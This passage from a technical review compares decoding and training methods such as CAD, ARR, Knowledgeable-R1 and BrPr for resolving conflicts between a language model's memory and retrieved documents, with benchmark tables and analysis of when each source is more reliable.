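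Llama 3 accounts for all of ARR's average gain on correction. It rose from 59.5 to 75.0, while the other three models lost two to four points. Llama 3 also gained 12 points on agreement, where there is no conflict, so much of its improvement probably comes from the form of its answers. With a document in the prompt, this model tends to copy extra words after the answer, which exact match counts as an error. Putting some weight on memory shortens its answers.

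The CoCoA row deserves some caution. At a constant $\tau$ of 1.5, CoCoA should behave exactly like CAD with $\alpha = 0.5$. Their scores are identical on Llama 2, but on Mistral CoCoA scored 55.5 on correction and CAD with $\alpha = 0.5$ scored 87.0, so something other than $\tau$ must have differed.

### What ARR costs on ordinary questions

Most questions involve no false document, so a method that guards against false documents shouldn't do much harm when there are none. On Natural Questions with accurate passages, ARR lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 60.4 to 48.4. Mistral and Llama 2 lost 2.4 and 3.1 points, and Llama 3 gained 4.8. Results on the other question sets were better, and Qwen gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA. Averaged over four standard question sets, ARR lowered the scores of three models by about one point each and raised Llama 3's by nearly two.

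Versions of the models with assistant training show the trade more plainly. ARR raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.8 to 24.5 on resistance and lowered it from 92.5 to 86.8 on correction. The chat version of Llama 2 13B gained 10.5 points on resistance but lost 17.8 on correction, which left it six points worse overall than ordinary RAG. (Qwen's assistant version answered in full sentences, so exact match was close to zero for every method.)

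The gate seems to matter more than the exact strength. With Qwen2.5 7B, fixing the strength at 0.5 gave 59.9 on TriState-Bench, compared with 63.3 when the divergence set it. But ordinary RAG scored 58.8, so on this model choosing the right direction with a crude strength added only about one point.

### Does correction need a $\tau$ above 1?

ARR uses values of $\tau$ above 1 on the grounds that resistance and agreement need interpolation while correction needs extrapolation. But the paper's own algebra implies that interpolation is enough for correction. It defines a correction case as one where memory prefers the wrong token and the context prefers the right one, so the reversal point lies below 1 and the right token is already ahead at $\tau = 1$.

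The paper also reports runs of every model at fixed values of $\tau$. The table shows exact match on correction for each model, with the average on resistance in the last column.

| $\tau$ | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 13B | Resistance, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 53.8 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 20.5 | 31.3 | 38.5 | 28.2 |
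| 0.75 | 70.5 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.25 | 44.5 | 90.8 | 77.5 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 33.0 | 87.0 | 58.5 | 80.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 21.8 | 70.5 | 25.8 | 66.0 | 0.4 |

Correction peaks at $\tau = 1$ on three models and at 0.75 on Llama 3, so the useful part of ARR is the shift towards memory. The paper doesn't test a version that keeps $\tau$ at 1 when the context is more confident, but such a version might do as well or better.

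The sweep also shows that ARR's token-by-token decisions give a better trade-off between correction and resistance than any single value of $\tau$. A constant $\tau$ of 0.5 scores higher than ARR on resistance (28.2 against 22.1) but gets only 32.8 on correction. A constant $\tau$ of 0.75 scores lower than ARR on both.

Extrapolation can help in a case the paper's definition leaves out, where the document shifts the model's probabilities too little to change its answer. Suppose the document lowers the probability of Paris only from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of Lyon from 0.1 to 0.4. The log-odds of Lyon rise from −2.20 to −0.41, which still favours Paris, and the reversal point is now 1.23. If Lyon is the desired answer, only a value above that will produce it. CAD addresses this situation, in which the model gives too little weight to its prompt.

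### Why overshooting does damage

CAD fails so badly on agreement, where both sources prefer the right answer, because it can boost unlikely tokens elsewhere in the vocabulary. The log-odds between two sensible answers don't show this effect. For example, memory might give a stray token a probability of one in a hundred million and the context one in ten thousand. At $\tau = 2$ each token's weight is $p_{\text{context}}^2 / p_{\text{memory}}$, so Lyon gets 4.9, Paris 0.1 and the stray token 1. After normalization, the stray token's probability is about 17%, up from 0.01% under the context alone.

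The tokens that benefit vary by model. Llama 3 kept writing after it had answered. When asked which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at $\tau = 0.75$ but copied a whole sentence about Sudan at $\tau = 2$. Qwen stopped early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral produced strings of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) describes a related fault in CAD. Dividing by the probability from memory favors tokens that were unlikely without the passage over an answer the model already knows. When a passage said that Rashida Jones played Zooey Rice and the question asked who played the part, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with ordinary decoding but answered "Zooey Rice" with CAD.

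### CAD's first results and the retests

These results differ sharply from the ones that made CAD popular. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, CAD raised LLaMA 30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7 on NQ-Swap and from 23.8 to 34.0 on ordinary Natural Questions. In the 2026 retest, it lowered Llama 3 8B's score on Natural Questions from 31.6 to 14.8.

The answer key is part of the explanation. NQ-Swap consists of Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names, and it counts the replacement name as correct. Resistance questions in TriState-Bench have the same structure but count the false name as wrong. CAD's gain on NQ-Swap is therefore evidence that it makes the model follow the document, which would count as harm wherever the model had known the true answer.

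That can't explain the losses on ordinary questions and on correction, where following the document is right under either key. The difference there is in the models. The LLaMA and OPT models of 2022 and 2023 made poor use of their prompts, so pushing them toward the document could help a lot. Models that already follow a correct document 90% of the time get mostly the side effects. Yuan and colleagues found the same contrast within one study, where CAD added 9.4 points to OPT 6.7B on Natural Questions and 0.3 to Llama 2 13B.

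Scoring may also contribute. Llama 3 8B with ordinary decoding scored 85.7 on TriviaQA in Wang and colleagues' tests and 54.4 in the ARR retest, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed considerably. A strict format exaggerates the harm from a method that makes answers run on, but it doesn't create the harm, since CAD lowered the score in both sets of tests, to 40.2 in the first and 18.6 in the second.

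AdaCAD, which was designed to avoid overshooting, beat ordinary decoding by an average of 2.4 points over four base models and six question sets, but about nine tenths of that gain came from NQ-Swap. On the other five sets, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.9 with ordinary decoding, 62.6 with AdaCAD, and 59.2 with CAD, whose strength Wang and colleagues tuned separately for each set.

The newest retest, run by Lee and colleagues in November 2026, found milder results on six assistant-trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. CAD gained 7.8 points on passages that contradict known facts, scored with an answer key like NQ-Swap's, and lost 2.1 points on ordinary passages. The loss reached 6.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

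### Changing what the second run sees

Lee and colleagues also question what CAD subtracts. Removing the passage from a prompt usually removes the instruction to use it as well, so the contrast mixes two effects. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), separates them with three runs. One has the full prompt. Another has the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and use the model's own knowledge. The third keeps the instruction but has an unrelated passage. With $\ell$, $\ell_D$ and $\ell_E$ for a token's log-probability in the three runs, its score is

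$$s = (1 + \gamma_D + \gamma_E)\,\ell - \gamma_D\,\ell_D - \gamma_E\,\ell_E$$

Swapping the passage moved the models' predictions about 22 times as far as reversing the instruction. But the instruction's effect was more concentrated where it was wanted, in cases where the passage contradicted the usual answer. When the passage agreed with that answer, the effect of the instruction shrank by 59% and the effect of the passage by 31%. FCD therefore gives more weight to the instruction ($\gamma_D = 1$) than to the passage ($\gamma_E = 0.5$). FCD gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. On NQ-Swap, stricter wording alone gained 3.4 points and FCD added another 6.5, so the improvement doesn't come only from rephrasing the prompt.

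FCD fixes CAD's side effects but still assumes that the retrieved passage is true. It therefore makes the model more likely to repeat a false passage, and Lee and colleagues advise anyone who retrieves from uncontrolled sources to check the passages first.

Other recent methods are designed to leave the probabilities unchanged whenever possible. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, train a small classifier on the model's attention patterns to predict a conflict, and use a CAD-style contrast only when the classifier predicts one. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the NQ-Swap score from 47.2 to 65.3 and lowered the TriviaQA score by 0.6 points, while CAD lowered the TriviaQA score by 32.8.

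Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, go further and mostly choose between $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. If the two distributions nearly agree and memory is decisive, their system copies the memory distribution exactly. Otherwise, if the context is decisive, it uses the context distribution. It falls back on a contrastive method when neither condition holds, which was rare.

In one test, a passage mentioned a 1978 announcement about relations between the US and China, but the model's memory contained the correct date of normalisation, January 1, 1979. Ordinary RAG, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all answered 1978, while the new system gave the correct date. However, the system protects memory only at steps where the document barely changes the next-token probabilities. If a document confidently gives Lyon as the answer, the two distributions diverge and the system follows the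 document.

### Access, cost and scale

Every method that contrasts two prompts runs the model twice for each token, which roughly doubles the work of generating an answer. The prompt without the document is short, so reading it adds little work. But FCD also uses an unrelated passage as long as the real one, and FCD's three runs took 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding.

The system also needs the model's probabilities over the vocabulary at every step under both prompts, and providers of closed models often don't supply them. Tao and Agrawal showed that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 sometimes abandoned a correct answer after reading an unhelpful passage, but couldn't apply any of these methods to the two models.

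Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model in these tests had 70 billion. Nearly all the questions were in English and had answers a few words long. ARR has only been run on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and its gains on resistance varied by a factor of two even among four models of similar size.

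## Training one model to use both sources

Most of the methods so far run the model at least twice for every question. A developer can instead use two paths during training and then answer each question in a single pass. CR-DPO and GuarantRAG also train on pairs of texts, with one text in each pair favouring each source, but both still run several paths when answering.

### Two answers in one output

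*DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the idea, trained T5 to write two answers one after the other, one from the supplied passage and one from memory. The researchers took questions from Natural Questions, such as which country borders both Belarus and Romania, each with a passage that contains the answer, and turned each into up to four training examples.

| Passage | Context answer | Memory answer |
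|---|---|---|
| Original text about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Same text with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Unrelated text about a Hindu epic | unanswerable | Ukraine |

For the second row, the model should write "contextual: Brazil, parametric: Ukraine".

On altered passages, the 11-billion-parameter model's context answer matched the passage 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model trained only on original passages. The gain came from the training examples, since a model trained on the same examples to give only a context answer scored 85.0%. The two-answer model gave identical answers for 18% of the altered passages. Without either the altered passages or the unanswerable examples in training, it did so more than 92% of the time.

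It is less clear that the second answer comes from memory. An answer from memory wouldn't depend on the passage, but this one was right 31.1% of the time with no passage, 44.7% with an altered passage and 74.9% with the original. With the original passage, the model must often have copied its context answer, so agreement between the two answers is poor evidence that either is right. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the altered passages gave the model hints, presumably through the text around the swapped name. An error in the passage could also end up in the second answer. When a passage credited Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud with founding psychoanalysis, both answers named Remak.

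### How Knowledgeable-R1 works

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* presents a training method called Knowledgeable-R1, which aims for one good answer instead of two visible ones. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and training makes the better answers more likely. An answer's advantage measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

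$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it.

Ordinary GRPO with RAG samples every answer with the document in the prompt. If the document is misleading and the model follows it every time, all the answers are wrong, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Knowledgeable-R1 adds answers that the model would rarely produce with the document in the prompt.

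1. The model answers several times without the document. Training compares these memory answers with each other.
2. The model answers several times with the document. Training compares these context answers with each other, and also with the memory answers.
3. The system puts the document back into the prompt and computes how probable each memory answer, including its reasoning, would be there. Training then raises or lowers that probability according to how the memory answer did against the combined group.

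Suppose a document gives Lyon as the capital of France. The model answers Paris once and Marseille once without the document, and Lyon twice with it.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage within its group | Advantage across both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, from memory | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Marseille, from memory | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Lyon, from the document | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Lyon, from the document | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

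The four rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the advantage for Paris is (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73. Step 3 applies this advantage with the document in the prompt, which trains the model to answer Paris even when the document is about Lyon. A context answer's total advantage is the sum of its two columns.

The last component is a softened penalty. Retrieved documents usually help, so memory answers tend to lose the cross-group comparison, and full penalties would teach the model to stop using them. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore multiplies their negative advantages in step 3 by a factor $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1, and leaves positive ones unchanged. It recalculates $\beta$ for each batch of questions. Advantages in a combined group sum to zero, so the published rule reduces to

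$$\beta = 2\,\frac{S_+}{|S_-|} - 1$$

kept within those limits, where $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the totals of the memory answers' positive and negative advantages. When memory does as well as the documents overall, $\beta$ is 1. When the positive total is half the negative one or less, $\beta$ is 0.01, and the penalty for Marseille shrinks from −0.58 to −0.006.

In the reported run, $\beta$ started at 0.23 and reached 0.01 by the eighth training step. Fixing it at 0.01 throughout gave nearly the same average accuracy on one question set (56.0% against 56.4%) and two points less on another. So most of the time, the method hardly penalises a wrong memory answer in step 3, even when the document was right. The model can still learn to follow a correct document because step 2 keeps its full rewards and penalties.

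### Results with false and accurate documents

The main test was ConFiQA, which pairs questions with accurate or deliberately altered passages. QA questions ask for a single fact, MR questions need several reasoning steps, and MC questions come with several conflicting facts. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | MR, accurate | MC, accurate | QA, accurate | MR, false | MC, false | QA, false |
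|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 27.7 | 24.7 | 31.7 | 25.9 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| RAG prompting | 65.7 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| GRPO with RAG | 77.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 19.7 | 26.0 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 37.3 | 29.4 |

When given false documents, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 37.3% on MC questions, compared with 19.7% for GRPO with RAG, 25.8% for the untrained model with no document and 8.1% for RAG prompting. The gain was much smaller on single-fact questions, where Knowledgeable-R1 did worse than the untrained model with no document. In resistance cases, where the untrained model knew the answer, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 79.6% of MC questions correctly, compared with 46.5% for GRPO. On single-fact questions, the figures were 66.0% and 62.5%.

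When the documents are fully accurate, Knowledgeable-R1 beat RAG prompting by 6.5 to 9.4 points, which supports the abstract's claim that accuracy does not suffer in that case. But RAG prompting involves no training. Compared with GRPO, which had the same data and the same number of sampled answers, Knowledgeable-R1 scored about two points lower on MR and MC and one point higher on QA. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 4.3 points lower than GRPO on MR, 2.6 lower on QA, and half a point higher on MC.

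An appendix reports this gap and shows that the developer can adjust it. Doubling the weight on context answers raised accuracy with accurate MC documents to 78.0%, slightly above GRPO, but lowered accuracy with false ones from 37.3% to 32.7%. That setting looks better for most uses because it is more accurate than GRPO with both kinds of document.

The advantage over GRPO was smaller with mixed documents, which are closer to what a search returns. Qwen gained 3.5 points on HotpotQA, 3.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.3 on MuSiQue. Llama gained 2.2 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA but lost 1.9 on MuSiQue.

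### Better arbitration or better recall?

Some of the improvement comes from better recall. When Qwen was given the MR questions without their false documents, its accuracy rose from 25.9% before training to 36.7% after. (The paper labels these figures MC, but they match its MR results.) GRPO with RAG also raised it, to 31.5%, although that training always included documents. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) isolates this effect by using reinforcement learning on factual questions with no documents or written reasoning, and attributes the gains mainly to better recall.

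Recall explains only part of the lead over GRPO, which had an MC score of 19.7% with false documents. Removing step 1 from the training objective lowered the score only from 37.3% to 35.5%, so most of the lead comes from the re-scoring in step 3.

On those MR questions, the trained model did better with a false document (43.9%) than with no document (36.7%), which fits neither explanation. A model that rejected the false document and relied on memory would score about the same both times. DisentQA's memory answers also improved when the model saw an altered passage, and the cause may be the same. An altered passage still contains true facts, and a model trained on thousands of such passages may learn to work out what the original said. That skill would help little with an unaltered but outdated article.

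### Writing the memory down first

*Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to have the model answer from memory before it reads the documents, a step Knowledgeable-R1 doesn't include. The researchers first prompted the model for background knowledge about the question, then gave it the resulting text, called the prior, along with the documents. The paper's training method, BrPr, teaches the model to use the prior and then to do without it.

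1. A frozen copy of the original model writes the prior.
2. The system keeps the prior with probability $\lambda = 0.5$ and otherwise discards it.
3. The model answers 16 times from the question, the documents and the prior, if there is one. GRPO compares the answers, using F1 as the reward.

The finished model can answer in two steps with a prior, or in one step without it. The table shows exact match on Natural Questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first document is always accurate, and the others are irrelevant or contain a planted wrong answer.

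| Method | 1 document | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning over documents | 59.5 | 52.4 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| Untrained, prior first | 53.0 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 41.9 |
| GRPO with RAG | 69.7 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| BrPr, one step | 69.9 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| BrPr, two steps | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.6 |

Without training, the prior raised the score by 5.2 points with ten documents, when many were bad, and lowered it by 6.5 points when the only document was accurate. Training removed nearly all of that loss. With ten documents, one-step BrPr came within 0.3 points of the two-step version and beat GRPO by 3.3 points, although GRPO alone accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained model.

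Yuan and colleagues argue that dropping the prior transfers its benefit into the weights. If $J_2$ and $J_1$ are the log-probabilities of the right answer with and without the prior, training maximises $\lambda J_2 + (1-\lambda)J_1$. They rewrite this as

$$J_2 - (1-\lambda)(J_2 - J_1)$$

and show that, on average, the gap $J_2 - J_1$ is the divergence between the model's answers with and without the prior. Training therefore pulls the one-step answers towards the two-step ones. But the algebra would hold for any text in place of the prior, including useless text, so only experiments can show that something carries over.

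The measured effect was small. When the five retrieved documents always included the accurate one, one-step BrPr scored 59.9, compared with 59.3 for a version that always kept the prior during training and 58.8 for GRPO. Randomly dropping the prior therefore added 0.6 points.

One-step BrPr barely improves on GRPO when the accurate document is missing, which is when a prior should matter most. When the researchers removed that document from the top five results, one-step BrPr scored 17.3 and GRPO scored 16.2. Two-step BrPr scored 20.7, and the same model with no documents scored 25.7. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, one-step BrPr scored two to three points lower than GRPO. Skipping the prior saved only about a hundredth of a second per question in their test, so the two-step version seems better unless speed is critical.

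### Turning documents into temporary weights

The methods above teach a model to weigh a document in its prompt. *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) moves the document's content from the prompt into the model's weights, so that retrieved facts should act like remembered ones. P-RAG, the competitor in GuarantRAG's tests, trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for every document. The paper's system, DyPRAG, instead trains a small network to produce the adapter from the model's internal vector for the document. The model answers using the adapter, which the system then discards. On four question sets, Llama 3 8B had an average F1 of 36.2 with DyPRAG, 30.9 with standard RAG, and 43.7 with both the adapter and the document's text in the prompt.

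An independent test found that the adapters carry little of the documents' content. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wu and Han (2025) measured how often responses contained the right answer instead of using F1, which favors the short responses that adapters tend to produce. On news from 2025, which the models could not have seen in training, Llama 3.2 1B got 8.5% right with no document, 9.2% with DyPRAG and 64.2% with ordinary RAG. DyPRAG's adapters were also almost equally similar to each other whether or not their passages were related, so they may mostly teach the model a style of answering. The separately trained P-RAG adapters held some facts but scored only 13.5%. Using them together with the documents' text worked best, at 71.2%.

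Newer systems store text better. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) trains its adapter generator with two paths. One copy of the model reads the document and the question, and a second copy learns to imitate the first using only the question and the adapter. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for a 284-billion-parameter model. With an adapter and no document, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without the adapter. This accuracy measures storage, but a stored fact may still be hard to use. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) found that adapters held recoverable facts that the model could not retrieve from the question alone.

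Moving a document into the model's weights doesn't remove a conflict with its memory either. In Tan and colleagues' tests on 300 film questions, Llama 3.2 1B answered 22.7% correctly on its own. About half of those correct answers became wrong with DyPRAG, and slightly more did with standard RAG.

### Does the learned balance carry over?

A trained model has a fixed tendency to rely on retrieved documents, but the share of bad documents varies between search systems. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* varied that share during training and tested on the same MR questions each time.

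| False documents in training | GRPO, accurate | Knowledgeable-R1, accurate | GRPO, false | Knowledgeable-R1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6 | 72.1 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 25% | 74.9 | 73.8 | 20.0 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 77.6 | 75.1 | 26.9 | 43.9 |

The researchers conclude that the model learns to recognise unreliable documents, not just how common they are. The table only weakly supports this. As false documents become rare in training, Knowledgeable-R1's lead over GRPO when tested with them shrinks from 17 points to 3, and its score falls to 17.3%, not far above the untrained model's 13.5%.

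The model trained on 50% false documents also did best with accurate ones, so a developer who expects few false documents would probably still benefit from training on many. Compared with GRPO at the same setting, it scores 2.5 points lower on accurate documents and 17.0 points higher on false ones. It scores higher overall if more than about 13% of the documents are false.

A change in the kind of error may matter more than a change in the error rate. ConFiQA's false passages are made the same way for training and testing. BrPr had a harder test because it was trained on sets that always included an accurate document, then tested on ordinary search results that often lacked one. With one of the two ranking methods, its one-step version scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO with five documents and 1.0 point lower with twenty.

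The reward also determines which source the model learns to rely on. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a model on ConFiQA for the opposite purpose, to make it follow the passage even when the passage contradicts its memory. The paper also cites earlier evidence that training a model on questions it can already answer makes it rely more on memory, so later training for another purpose could change the balance between the two sources again.

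### What a single answer hides

DisentQA prints both answers, but Knowledgeable-R1 and one-step BrPr print only one. If the system keeps its retrieved documents, an auditor can still notice when the model overrides them. For example, the answer "Argentina" doesn't match the PBS News report of Spain's win. But as in ordinary RAG, the auditor can't notice when a document overrides the model's memory, as happens when a planted falsehood succeeds.

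The disagreement may appear in the model's written reasoning, but not reliably. DyPRAG makes auditing even harder because the document isn't in the prompt, so the model can't quote it. Tang and colleagues rate the interpretability of such systems as low, including those that combine the adapter with the text.

A developer can recover some of what is lost by running the finished model again without documents, either on a sample of questions or whenever a mistake would be costly. This takes little compute because the prompt is short, and a separate run avoids the leaks that affected DisentQA's memory answers. The new answers reflect the model's memory after training, which may differ from its memory before. The extra run also makes the system dual-path again for those questions, so someone still has to decide which answer to believe when the two differ.

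## Which source should prevail

When the memory answer and the context answer differ, a system that can give only one should choose the one more likely to be right, given what is known about the question and the sources, such as the question's subject, the age of the documents and how often similar documents have been right. What counts as right depends on the task, because the answer to a factual question should be true of the world, but a summary should match its document even if the document is wrong.

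The rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If repeating a false document would do more harm than keeping an outdated answer, the system should require a higher probability that the document is correct before following it.

### When following the context pays

Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model gets right from memory and $d$ the share it gets right with documents. Both shares include the questions it gets right either way, so those cancel in the difference:

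$$d - a = P(\text{only context right}) - P(\text{only memory right})$$

Always following the context therefore beats always trusting memory only if contexts are right more often than memory is.

The same quantities give the odds for a single conflict. If the two sources err independently on questions of a given kind, and exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the context are

$$\frac{d\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-d)}$$

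Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents are right 80% of the time. On a subject where memory is right 60% of the time, when the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds favor the documents by 0.32 to 0.12, so they are right in 73% of these conflicts. That falls to 17% on a famous subject where memory is right 95% of the time, and rises to 94% on an obscure one where memory is right 20% of the time. The documents are equally accurate in all three cases, so their accuracy alone isn't enough to decide which answer to follow.

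In practice, the two sources' errors are rarely independent. If both sources get the same hard questions wrong, they conflict less often, and the better source is right in a larger share of the conflicts.

### How often each source is right

Wang and colleagues, who built Astute RAG, compared answers from memory with answers from retrieved documents, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They tested about 1,000 ordinary questions with ten Google results each. Exactly one of the two answers was right in 19.2% of cases. In those conflicts, memory was right 47.4% of the time and the documents were right 52.6% of the time.

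That makes 192 conflicts per 1,000 questions, with memory right in about 91 and the documents right in about 101. Always following the documents would give only about 10 more right answers than always trusting memory. Choosing the correct source in every conflict would add about a further 91.

The 52.6% is Claude's accuracy when answering from Google results, which isn't quite the same as the accuracy of the results themselves. If Claude ignored a correct passage, its context answer still counted as wrong.

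The near tie also hides differences between the question sets.

| Question set | Memory alone | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Natural Questions | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 50.4% | 58.0% |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 29.8% | 36.0% |

Trusting memory on the first two sets and the documents on the last two would have scored about 57.7% overall, compared with 55.5% for always following the documents. So a rule based on the type of question, even one chosen with hindsight, captures only about a quarter of the possible gain, and the rest depends on judging individual conflicts.

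Most tests of newer models use questions about recent news, where documents have a much larger advantage. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) wrote questions from news articles and tested models on 200 of those questions, which covered events in November and December 2025. Each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. Braintrust, a company that sells testing tools for AI systems, ran 1,329 questions from the same benchmark in August 2026 for *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026). Those questions covered events as far back as May 2025.

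| Model | Test | Memory alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Zhang and colleagues | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Braintrust | 2.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Braintrust | 24.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Braintrust | 50.7% | 84.8% |

These scores don't measure how often memory and search conflicted, but they limit how often memory could have been the better source. GPT-5.6 Terra got 15.2% of the questions wrong with search. Even if it knew the answers to all of those from memory, search must have been right in at least 76% of the cases where only one of the two was right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the minimum is 86%.

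The benchmark favours retrieved documents because its questions are supposed to be unanswerable from knowledge available before 2025, and its answer key comes from news articles that a search can find. Older benchmarks favour memory, since their answers have had time to enter the training data. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a test meant to require difficult web searches, without web access. A figure for how often memory or retrieval is right is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the age of the questions.

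### Facts that change

Even within one test, the age of an event strongly affects how much search helps. In Braintrust's results, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 64% from memory on questions about May 2025 events, but only 34% on those about December events. With search, it scored 80% and 86%. The advantage of search was about 16 points for the May events and 51 for the December events.

Models also answer less accurately from memory when the answers change quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested models without internet access on FreshQA, a fixed set of questions with changing answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 74.3% right overall and 46.8% on the fast-changing questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70.8% and 42.9%.

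A correct answer without documents may also be a guess. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock in 2025, GPT-5.2 correctly named the CIA without searching, apparently by reasoning from the agency's history of covert operations. Such an answer deserves less trust than a remembered fact, but a system that compares finished answers may not be able to distinguish the two.

A system can estimate from the question how often the answer is likely to change, since the holder of an office changes more often than the author of a novel. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar) investigates whether such estimates can help models resolve conflicts over facts that changed after training. Models may need the help, because DYNAMICQA found that a document overrides their answers less often on facts that change over time than on facts that don't.

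Retrieved text can be out of date too. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models a current statement together with either an unrelated note or an older version of the same fact. The prompt made the chronological order clear. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly with the unrelated note but only 33 with the older version, and all 41 new errors repeated the obsolete fact. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% to 87.8%.

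Memory may have contributed to those errors. In one example, the "newer" statement credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd and the older one to Pierre Beaumarchais, the play's real author. Both models could switch to Beaumarchais once his name appeared in the prompt. Because obsolete text can do this much harm, a system should compare the document's date with the question's date rather than assume that retrieved text is newer than the model's training data.

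### Obscure facts

Memory is weakest on facts that few texts mention, which is probably why documents helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet on PopQA. But a model can answer wrongly from memory even when the fact is in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, yet failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly. Letting them reason first reduced those failures to 11–12%. The study links failed recall to how popular a fact is and to the direction of the question, such as whether it gives the book and asks for the author or the reverse.

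The memory path can be more reliable than it appears from a quick answer. If the two sources conflict over an obscure but old fact, running the memory path again with reasoning might resolve the conflict. This won't help with events after training.

### Retrieval precision and source quality

Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved passages that contain the right answer. Wang and colleagues found that for most of their models, conflicts were most common when precision was about 10% and generally became rarer as it rose. They were also much less common at 0%, which the researchers suggest is because searches with no useful result mostly return irrelevant pages that give the model no rival answer. Conflict is therefore a sign that the results may be poor, but its absence doesn't show that they are good.

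A system can't observe precision directly without already knowing the right answer, but it can observe how the search went. In Braintrust's test, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 91% of the time after one You.com search and 49% after five or more. Hard questions probably cause both the extra searches and the errors, but the number of searches still helps estimate whether the final answer is right.

If a model always follows the retrieved documents, its answer can also depend on which search tool supplied them. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 186 of the 1,329 questions correctly with only one of two tools, You.com's search or OpenAI's built-in search. When asked how many seats a party had won in Iraq's 2025 election, it correctly answered 26 with one tool but answered 30 with the other.

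Some subjects have less reliable documents than others. Averaged over four models, accuracy with search was 88.1% on sports and 74.6% on disasters and accidents, where casualty figures often change as a story develops. Raising the limit from five results of each type to twenty led to more repeated text and fewer passages dated close to the event. Many news outlets republish the same agency report, so a rule that counts matching pages may count one source ten times.

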